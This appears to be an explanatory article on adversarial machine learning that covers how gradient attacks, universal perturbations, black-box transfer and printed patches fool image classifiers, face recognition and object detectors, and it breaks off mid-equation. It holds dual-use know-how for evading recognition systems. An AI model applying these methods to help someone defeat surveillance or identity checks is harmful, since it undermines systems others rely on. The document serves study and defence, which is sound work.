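# Adversarial patterns against face and object recognition, and whether the same attacks work on image generators

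## How recognition systems and image generators work, and what an adversarial input is

An adversarial pattern is an image, sticker, garment or face-paint design computed to make a recognition system give a wrong answer. Some are faint textures spread over a whole photograph, which most viewers would never notice, and others are conspicuous printed squares. They are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical way models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), counts more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

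The attacks target two kinds of model, recognisers and generators. Recognisers, such as classifiers, face recognition systems and object detectors, label or match what is in an image. Generators produce an image from a text prompt, sometimes with an input image as well. Nearly all the early work on these attacks concerned recognisers.

### Classifiers

A classifier is the simplest recogniser. A colour photograph reaches it as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. In the standard design, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe it, a feature extractor boils the grid down to a much shorter list of numbers, and a linear layer turns that list into one score per class. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores s into positive numbers that add up to 1:

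pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The network outputs the class with the largest p. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise p for the correct class on labelled examples.

An attacker can use the same machinery in reverse, changing the image to change the scores. Because pixel values vary almost continuously, gradient methods can calculate how each score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, then adjust the pixels accordingly. Vassilev and colleagues count this as an advantage of images over other kinds of data. Text is not continuous, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", and this affects attacks on prompts.

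### Face recognition systems

A face recognition system compares faces rather than sorting them into a fixed list of classes, because most of the people it will be used on were not in its training data. A detector finds the face in the picture, an alignment step rotates and scales it into a standard position, and a network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The system then compares that embedding with a stored one.

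*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives the size of the data at each step in a typical system. A surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to an embedding of 512 numbers, and finally to one similarity score. With three colour values per pixel, the aligned face contains 37,632 numbers, so anyone trying to change the embedding has many values to adjust.

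The network in that example comes from *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained it as an ordinary classifier in which each class was a person. One of their training sets held 5.8 million images of 85,000 identities. They added a penalty that forced each face to be closer, by a fixed angle, to the centre of its own identity than plain softmax would require. During training, the typical angle between a face and that centre fell from about 90 degrees to about 30. They then removed the final layer and kept the embedding. A face recogniser of this kind is a classifier without its final layer, which is one reason to expect attacks on classifiers to work on it too.

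Comparison usually means cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a score above a threshold, which varies by system, counts as a match. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system built on ArcFace, uses 0.35, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a crowd-monitoring system that also uses ArcFace, uses 0.72, or about 44 degrees. Its designers chose that value using 200 test pairs, on which 93 percent of the matches the system declared were correct and it found 81 percent of the true matches.

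A low threshold produces more false matches between strangers, and a high one produces more false non-matches, where the system fails to match two pictures of the same person. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* names the rates of these two errors as the key metrics in NIST's evaluations. The threshold also determines whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a pattern lowers the similarity between two photographs of one person from 0.80 to 0.50. The pattern hides its wearer if the threshold is 0.72, but the system still matches the photographs if the threshold is 0.35. The success rate of an attack on face recognition is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

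In verification, a face recognition system compares two images and accepts or rejects the match, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In identification, it ranks a gallery of stored faces by their similarity to a new one. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes both tasks.

An attacker could target any stage. If the detector misses the face, the later stages don't run, and *CipherFace* (2025) cites research that attributes up to 42 percent of a system's overall performance to detection and another 6 percent to alignment. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an earlier face recognition model, from 98.87 to 99.63 percent, which removes about two thirds of its errors. Much of the research nevertheless targets the embedding. *AuraMask* (2026),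 a tool that alters photographs before people post them online, targets it because the distance between embeddings decides identity. *AuraMask* also assumes that the system will compare one altered picture with one unaltered picture, which is realistic for people who can alter the photographs they upload but not the passport photograph already on file.

### Object detectors

An object detector locates and classifies the objects in an image, whose number isn't known in advance. A common design starts from thousands of candidate boxes of different sizes and positions. For each box, the network outputs a correction to its edges, a confidence score for whether it contains an object, and a score for each possible class. The software discards boxes whose confidence score falls below a threshold.

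Several surviving boxes usually cover the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it heavily, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Some newer detectors learn to output a single box per object and skip this step.

Hiding from a detector is in one respect harder than fooling a classifier. A classifier gives only one answer for the attacker to change. A detector may place dozens of candidate boxes around a person, and the pattern has to push the confidence of every box below the threshold, because the detector will report a person if even one box isn't suppressed.

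### Text-to-image diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to make images by learning to repair them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later generators built on. Take a training image x₀, pick a random step t between 1 and 1,000, draw random noise ε, and mix the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. With the schedule Ho and colleagues used, less than 1 percent of the original image's strength remains at step 1,000. A network called the denoiser receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs its estimate ε̂ of the noise. Its training loss is the squared error between actual and predicted noise, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

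L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because the formula above gives either one from the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states this explicitly and adds that the best possible denoiser returns the average of all the noise that could have produced the noisy image. When the noise is heavy, very many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and the denoiser is trained toward an average of them.

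To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time. In the original procedure, it also adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last. Ho and colleagues used all 1,000 steps. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) explains that later variants skip many of them, with some loss of quality.

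In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) made the denoiser respond to a prompt. They added a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a series of embeddings, and connected it to the denoiser through cross-attention, which weights the parts of the prompt differently for each region of the picture. The loss keeps the same form, but the denoiser's estimate now also depends on the encoded prompt.

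They also moved the whole process from pixels to a compressed representation. A separately trained encoder compresses each image into a smaller grid, the latent representation, and a decoder turns latents back into images. They tested compression factors from 1 to 32 per side; at a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. They wanted to reduce computation, since training a strong diffusion model on pixels often took hundreds of days of computing on a single graphics processor. To generate an image, such a latent diffusion model processes the prompt with the text encoder, repeatedly denoises a grid of random latents under the guidance of the prompt, and passes the result through the decoder once.

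An image generator does not use its image encoder when the only input is text, but it does when the user supplies a picture to edit. In a common form of image-to-image generation, the encoder compresses the picture, the software adds noise for part of the schedule, and the denoiser removes the noise under a new prompt. The more noise the software adds, the less of the original remains. Users can also train a generator further on a handful of pictures so that it learns a face or a style. The encoder processes those pictures too, and its output is used to compute the training loss.

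A pixel-space diffusion model works the same way but has no encoder or decoder. It adds noise directly to the pixels, and the denoiser works on them at full size or on a smaller version that other models enlarge. A perturbation designed to disrupt an image encoder therefore has nothing to act on. Rombach and colleagues describe their encoder as a way to strip out detail that people cannot perceive, but they are describing its effect on ordinary photographs. A faint perturbation may still survive encoding, because an attacker can design it with the encoder in mind.

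### CLIP, a recogniser inside generators

Rombach and colleagues trained their model's text encoder together with the denoiser. Several later generators, including the first Stable Diffusion models, used a pretrained text encoder from CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible combinations of image and text. Training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of all the other combinations. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the result a joint embedding space, in which a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" lie close together.

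CLIP can classify images without further training. The user embeds the names of the classes and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples ResNet-50 was trained on. Its embeddings also help to steer image generation, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes. Some generators therefore contain half of a recogniser, and may inherit the weaknesses of that half.

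### Adversarial inputs and the attacker's choices

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define an adversarial example by comparing a model f₁ with a human annotator f₂. An altered image x* is adversarial if

f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x*) while f₂(x) = f₂(x*)

and if the two images also lie within a small distance of each other in the features the human uses. Nobody can measure that distance directly. Researchers commonly substitute a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow to each pixel. A budget of 8/255 means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on the scale of 255, about 3 percent of the range.

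Kilany and Mahfouz go further and describe the perturbations as imperceptible. This is too narrow for much of the work on physical objects, where people can see the pattern but aren't fooled by it. It is more useful to define an adversarial input broadly, as one that someone has computed to make a model give an output its designers would call wrong. The attack doesn't change the model. Attacks that corrupt the training data are a separate subject, which Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning. The distinction is less clear for cloaks, which are small perturbations that people add to their own pictures so that models learn or copy them badly, because a cloak may take effect when someone else trains a model.

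An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer and is generally harder. In face recognition, the untargeted form is called dodging, where the system fails to match people to themselves, and the targeted form is called impersonation, where it matches them to a chosen other person. The attack success rate is the share of trials that produce the intended error, so a high rate for dodging is little evidence that impersonation would work.

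Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings and can calculate gradients directly. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that this happens often in practice, because companies rarely publish their models' parameters, but Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box attacks as a way to test a model against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model. One option is to send it many queries and learn from its answers. Another is to compute the pattern on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and hope that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Real cases often fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

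A digital attack alters the image file that reaches the model, while a physical attack alters the scene that a camera records. A physical pattern therefore has to work despite printing, distance and changing light. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list physical attacks that use stickers, clothing, 3D-printed objects, projected light and sound. Small changes across the whole image suit digital attacks, and a limit such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel value keeps them faint. Physical attacks more often use an adversarial patch, a large change confined to one region, where the pixels can take any printable colour.

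### Where the definition stops fitting

That definition applies only when the model's task has a correct answer. A photograph of a stop sign has a correct label, and two photographs either show the same person or do not. The attacker therefore knows which score to lower, and anyone can check afterwards whether the label changed.

The condition f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x*) is not a reliable test for an attack on an image generator. A request for a red car on a beach has many acceptable results, and two runs with the same prompt but different starting noise give different pictures, so the condition holds even when nobody has altered the input. Fixing the starting noise removes this randomness, but a changed picture may still match the request.

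Researchers have not settled on terms for this. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion, their term for adversarial examples at deployment, under predictive AI but not generative AI. Under generative AI, they list prompt injection and "misaligned outputs". Truong and colleagues write about adversarial attacks on diffusion models, but they mainly mean inputs that make an unmodified model produce sensitive content. In that usage, a picture can match the prompt exactly and still count as a failure, because the designers wanted the model to refuse.

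Image generators contain quantities that an attacker can change, such as the embedding of a prompt, the latent representation of an input image and the denoiser's prediction error. Gradient methods apply to these much as they apply to class scores. However, changing any of them may not spoil the finished picture in the way the attacker intends, because the generator may just produce another acceptable image.

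## How a small change to an image flips a classifier's answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled them all as ostriches. Across 64 images, the average change to a pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps out of 255.

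They treated the attack as a constrained optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the task is to find the smallest change r that makes the classifier f output l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This problem is too hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a deep network, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label l, which is small when the network gives l a high probability. They then searched for a weighting that kept the change small but still produced the label.

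The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely legible, yet a classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that changes made to fool one network sometimes fooled another. They split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Altered digits that always fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9 percent of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, that figure rose to 43 percent, while random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3 percent of digits.

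*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) suggested that adversarial inputs might lie in improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that adversarial inputs fill broad regions and that even very simple classifiers have them.

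### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. Adding a change δ to the image moves the score by

w · δ = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ

Suppose the attacker can change each value by at most ε. To raise the score most, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

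A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 2/255, the aligned change moves the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most of the terms cancel. The typical movement, measured as one standard deviation, is then

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

Both changes alter every value by the same tiny amount, but the aligned one has 388 times the effect. In a two-class classifier whose score is the logarithm of the odds, shifting the score by 11.8 is enough to turn 99.9 percent confidence in the right answer into 99 percent confidence in the wrong one.

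As an image gets larger, the effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number. This is why a classifier can cope well with camera noise and still be easy to attack.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts, because such networks are easier to train. Over a short distance, the loss changes almost in a straight line, and its gradient plays the role that the weights play in the linear example. This gave them a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

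x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L(x, y) is the loss for the correct label y, usually −log p for that label. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation, which also computes gradients in training, to find how the loss changes with each pixel. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds a final step of clipping any pixel that has left the valid range.

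The method takes little computation, since it needs only one gradient, and it worked on every kind of model tested. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of digits with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For a photograph classified by GoogLeNet, a much larger network, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer, which is less than 2 steps out of 255.

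### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

One large step works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack called projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

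The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π keeps the result within the budget by pulling back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the best result.

Such a search could get stuck on a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. It ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. The researchers took this as evidence, though not proof, that attacks relying on gradients alone were unlikely to do much better.

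They then used the attack as part of a defence. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has made each image as hard as the budget allows:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent and trains the network on the altered versions.

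Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 percent under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8 percent under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. These 2017 results cover only one benchmark and don't show how robust the best classifiers are today.

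The difference between 56.1 and 45.8 percent shows how much a robustness figure depends on the attack used to measure it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on images altered by their one-step method, which cut its error rate on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to handle that attack's narrow set of perturbations but had no resistance to the multi-step version. Any accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

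The protection also depends on the limit set on perturbation size during training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after perturbations exceeded that limit. An adversarial patch falls outside such a limit because it can change a few pixels by any amount.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would change a classifier's answer on most images. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, adds it, and scales the result back if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this over the whole set until the perturbation changes enough labels.

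"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computes perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tests them on 50,000 others, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding a single perturbation to all the new images changed between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of their labels, depending on which of six classifiers was tested. Even a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed more than 30 percent of labels on GoogLeNet. But the attacker had little control over the new labels, because the classifiers assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant classes.

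To explain why a single perturbation can change the labels of most images, the researchers examined the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier switches from one label to another. For each of many photographs, they computed the direction of the shortest route to the boundary. These directions had a great deal in common. If they were unrelated, no single perturbation could work for most images. A random perturbation made up only of the 100 most common directions changed 38 percent of labels on new images. A completely random perturbation of the same size changed 10 percent, and the one computed by the researchers' algorithm changed 85 percent.

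The perturbations also worked on other classifiers, though less well. One computed for the VGG-19 network changed at least 53 percent of labels on each of the other five networks, but for some other pairs the figure was about 40 percent. Training on perturbed images helped only slightly. After training, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2 percent of labels on the most vulnerable network, down from 93.7 percent, and a second round of training brought no further improvement.

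Universal perturbations matter for physical attacks because an attacker can't change a printed pattern for each photograph. The same pattern has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen.

### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients can send the target a set of inputs, record the labels it returns, train a surrogate model on the inputs and labels, and compute adversarial inputs on the surrogate with the methods above. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes such an attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries to each, the attack made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19 percent of the adversarial inputs and Google's 88.94 percent.

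These figures overstate the danger to commercial products of the time. According to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which covers the same experiments, the researchers had trained the hosted classifiers themselves by uploading MNIST digits to the companies' services. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost a third of the pixel range. Amazon's documentation also indicated that its model was a form of logistic regression, and the fast gradient sign method works best on linear models like this.

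*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked a more realistic target, Google Cloud Vision, an image recognition service that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The attackers knew neither the data nor the model's design, and they relied on queries to the service instead of a surrogate model. In such attacks, the attacker changes the image slightly, sees how the answer changes, and works out from many trials how to adjust the pixels.

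Some query attacks work without estimating gradients. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) describes a search that tries changes to individual pixels and keeps the most damaging ones. For high-resolution images, strong changes to about 50 randomly chosen pixels often flipped the classifier's answer.

Queries take time and money, and the operator of the service may notice thousands of nearly identical images. Training a surrogate takes few queries, or none if the attacker can collect similar training data elsewhere, but the attack's success then depends on how well it transfers to the target model.

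### Why adversarial inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes to an image add up because networks respond almost linearly to small changes. Their one-step attack relies on a linear approximation, so its success supports this explanation. A comparison with radial basis function networks also supports it. These networks are strongly nonlinear and give confident answers only near examples they have learned. One such network still mislabelled 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2 percent.

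But near-linearity leaves much unexplained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) cites research showing that some adversarial inputs lie where the linear approximation fails and that less linear classifiers are not more robust. The linear account also explains why a perturbation aligned with the weights has a large effect, but not why training produces weights that favor features so different from the ones people look at.

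Another proposed explanation is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies very close to any region that covers half the surface. In 150,528 dimensions, more than 99.99 percent of a sphere of radius 1 lies within a distance of 0.01 of any such region. If a classifier labeled half of that sphere "cat" and the other half "dog", nearly every "dog" would be a tiny step from a "cat", whatever the shape of the boundary between them.

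*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses this property, called concentration of measure, to prove a theorem about classifiers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives the general definition, which is based on the largest share of a space that can lie further than ε from a region covering at least half of that space. In many high-dimensional spaces, this share shrinks exponentially as ε grows.

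Real classifiers make few errors, so the regions where they are wrong cover much less than half the space. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tested whether even a small error rate could put an error close to most points. The researchers trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from, a task with a simple, exactly known answer. Several networks classified most random points correctly, yet most points were still close to an error.

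However, photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues object that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets, so geometry alone can't rule them out. The theorems also don't explain why two classifiers would make the same mistake on the same altered image.

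Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations change patterns that really do help to predict the label but that people can't see. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

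E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. The network may learn to rely on faint textures that predict "cat" well in photographs but that an attacker can easily add to a picture of a dog.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether these small changes contain information that is useful for classifying ordinary images. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3 percent of ordinary, correctly labelled images correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The changes therefore contained patterns that also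 occur in real images of each class, and were not just quirks of the first network.

Some visible information may have leaked into the new labels, because each perturbation could have made an image look slightly more like its new class. To address this, the researchers ran a stricter test in which they relabelled every image of one class as the same other class, so anyone who learned from the visible content would get the test images wrong. The new network still classified 43.7 percent correctly.

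They also tried the reverse, using an adversarially trained network to filter the training images so that mostly robust features remained. A network given only ordinary training on the filtered images kept 48.2 percent accuracy under a small attack, compared with 4.5 percent for one trained on the originals. This is good evidence that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the network's design or how it learns.

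Not every adversarial input fits the theory, and some seem to be mere quirks. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite perturbations, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that fool one network but don't transfer to others and can't teach a second network anything useful. The fragile features in these experiments came from networks trained on labelled images, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are useful in any broader sense.

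The linear and feature explanations are compatible. The network's near-linear computation explains how thousands of tiny changes combine into a large one, and the fragile features it learned from the data explain why there is a direction of change that flips its answer.

### Why adversarial inputs transfer

Different networks that learn from similar images are likely to pick up some of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that changes those features will affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the stricter version of their relabelled images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial inputs most often fooled the designs that learned the most from those images. The theory predicts this pattern, but five designs is a small sample.

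Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier suggested that deep networks all resemble the same linear classifier. They computed adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The figure for the radial basis function network was 54.3 percent. With nine possible wrong digits, even the lower figure is well above chance, and a shared linear component can't easily account for all of that agreement.

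Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines the strength of a transferred attack. When the total size ‖δ‖₂ of the perturbation is at most ε and the loss is roughly linear, a perturbation computed on a surrogate raises the target's loss by

ΔL ≈ ε · ‖∇L_target‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients of the surrogate and the target. With full access to the target, cos θ is 1. So transfer depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes and on how well the two gradients line up.

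In high dimensions, an attack can transfer even when the surrogate's weights match the target's only loosely. Suppose the attacker of the linear classifier described earlier has a surrogate whose weights have the same sign as the target's on only 55 percent of the inputs. On the other 45 percent, the perturbation pushes the target's score the wrong way, so the cosine between the two sign patterns is 0.1. The transferred perturbation moves the target's score by about 1.2 instead of 11.8, but this is still 39 times the typical effect of random noise.

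Demontis and colleagues identified a third factor, the stability of the surrogate. If retraining the surrogate on a new sample of data would change its loss substantially, an attack may exploit a peculiarity that the target lacks. They tested all three factors on classifiers that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s and on Android malware detectors. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. Simpler surrogates generally produced attacks that transferred better than those from complex ones, and surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked almost as well.

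Demontis and colleagues recommend using the largest perturbation allowed to make the target model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, rather than stopping as soon as the label changes. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that slightly larger perturbations transferred much more often. But the neural networks in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments had just two hidden layers of 50 units each. They also used face images, but only in experiments on poisoned training data, so their results don't establish that the same factors determine whether attacks transfer between face recognition systems.

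Adversarial training also makes attacks transfer less well between models. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 87.3 percent accurate on unaltered images and 86.0 percent accurate against perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy. Accuracy fell to 64.2 percent when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy that had also undergone adversarial training. An attacker facing an adversarially trained model therefore does better with perturbations computed on a model trained the same way.

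## How a printed pattern survives the camera

Gradient attacks set every pixel of an image file to an exact value, but an attacker who prints the image and shows it to a camera loses that control. The printer gets some colours wrong, the page looks different depending on distance, angle and light, and the camera's sensor adds noise. A change of one or two steps out of 255 in a pixel's value may be too faint for the sensor to register.

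Distance alone can erase a fine pattern. Suppose a perturbation raises some pixel values by 8 and lowers their neighbours by 8, alternating like the squares of a chessboard. If the camera is far enough away that each of its pixels covers a two-by-two block of printed ones, the changes average to zero. A perturbation made of blocks eight pixels wide would survive the same averaging almost intact.

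### Photographing printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much of an ordinary digital attack survives being printed and photographed. They computed perturbations with full access to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and did not adapt them to printing. They printed altered and unaltered photographs on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on in normal indoor light. Software cropped each picture from the photo and warped it back into a square.

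Their main measure was the destruction rate. Among images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, this is the share that it got right again once the altered image had gone through the printer and camera. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images, and these are the results for a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of the prints | Destruction rate |
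|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Several steps, away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Several steps, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that was most effective on digital files was the least effective after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that multi-step attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photography destroy. In a second test that supports this, they kept only images that the multi-step attack had made the classifier mislabel with at least 80 percent confidence, and the destruction rate for the second attack in the table rose from 40.4 to 60.0 percent. The size of the perturbation also mattered. With a budget of 2/255, the destruction rate for the one-step attack was 61.1 percent.

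They also applied distortions digitally, one at a time, to see which ones made the attacks fail. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5 percent of the one-step attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90 percent of the multi-step attacks, so losing fine detail seems to matter more than a change in lighting.

These were easy conditions for the attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that the prints worked directly in front of the camera, with only small variations in lighting, distance and angle. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a test with a similar set-up in which printing destroyed digital perturbations with budgets between 2/255 and 16/255, and the classifier recognised the images correctly. When the researchers included the distortion in the optimisation, accuracy fell to zero in many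 cases. They used only six images, though, so the contrast with the 2016 results may partly reflect the choice of images, printer and classifier.

Even with better printers, printed patches still work less well than digital ones. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, computed patches to hide five objects, including a car and a cup, from two object detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch pasted into the image file, and 0.90 with the same patches printed on a machine that costs about $35,000. The researchers used the default settings of a standard software library, so a determined attacker might do better.

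They traced part of the problem to colour and part to noise. Printing and photographing a patch changed the values of 99 percent of its pixels on average. Even in a still scene under constant laboratory lighting, 78 percent of pixels changed between photographs taken 30 seconds apart. Both percentages include pixels whose values changed by only one step, so the patches' loss of effect on the detectors is the more informative result.

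### Expectation over transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made these distortions part of the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformations, looks for an altered image x′ that works on average across many simulated conditions:

max over x′ of E over t [ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is one simulated way of viewing the image, such as turning it by 10 degrees and darkening it slightly. The first term is high when the classifier gives the image the chosen wrong label y′ under t. The second measures how different the altered and original images look under t, and λ sets the weight of that difference. At every step, the attack draws new random values of t, computes the gradient for each, and moves the pixels in the average direction.

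A linear classifier with weights w shows what the averaging does. If condition t acts on a perturbation δ as a matrix Aₜ, the average movement of the score is

E[w · Aₜδ] = E[Aₜᵀw] · δ

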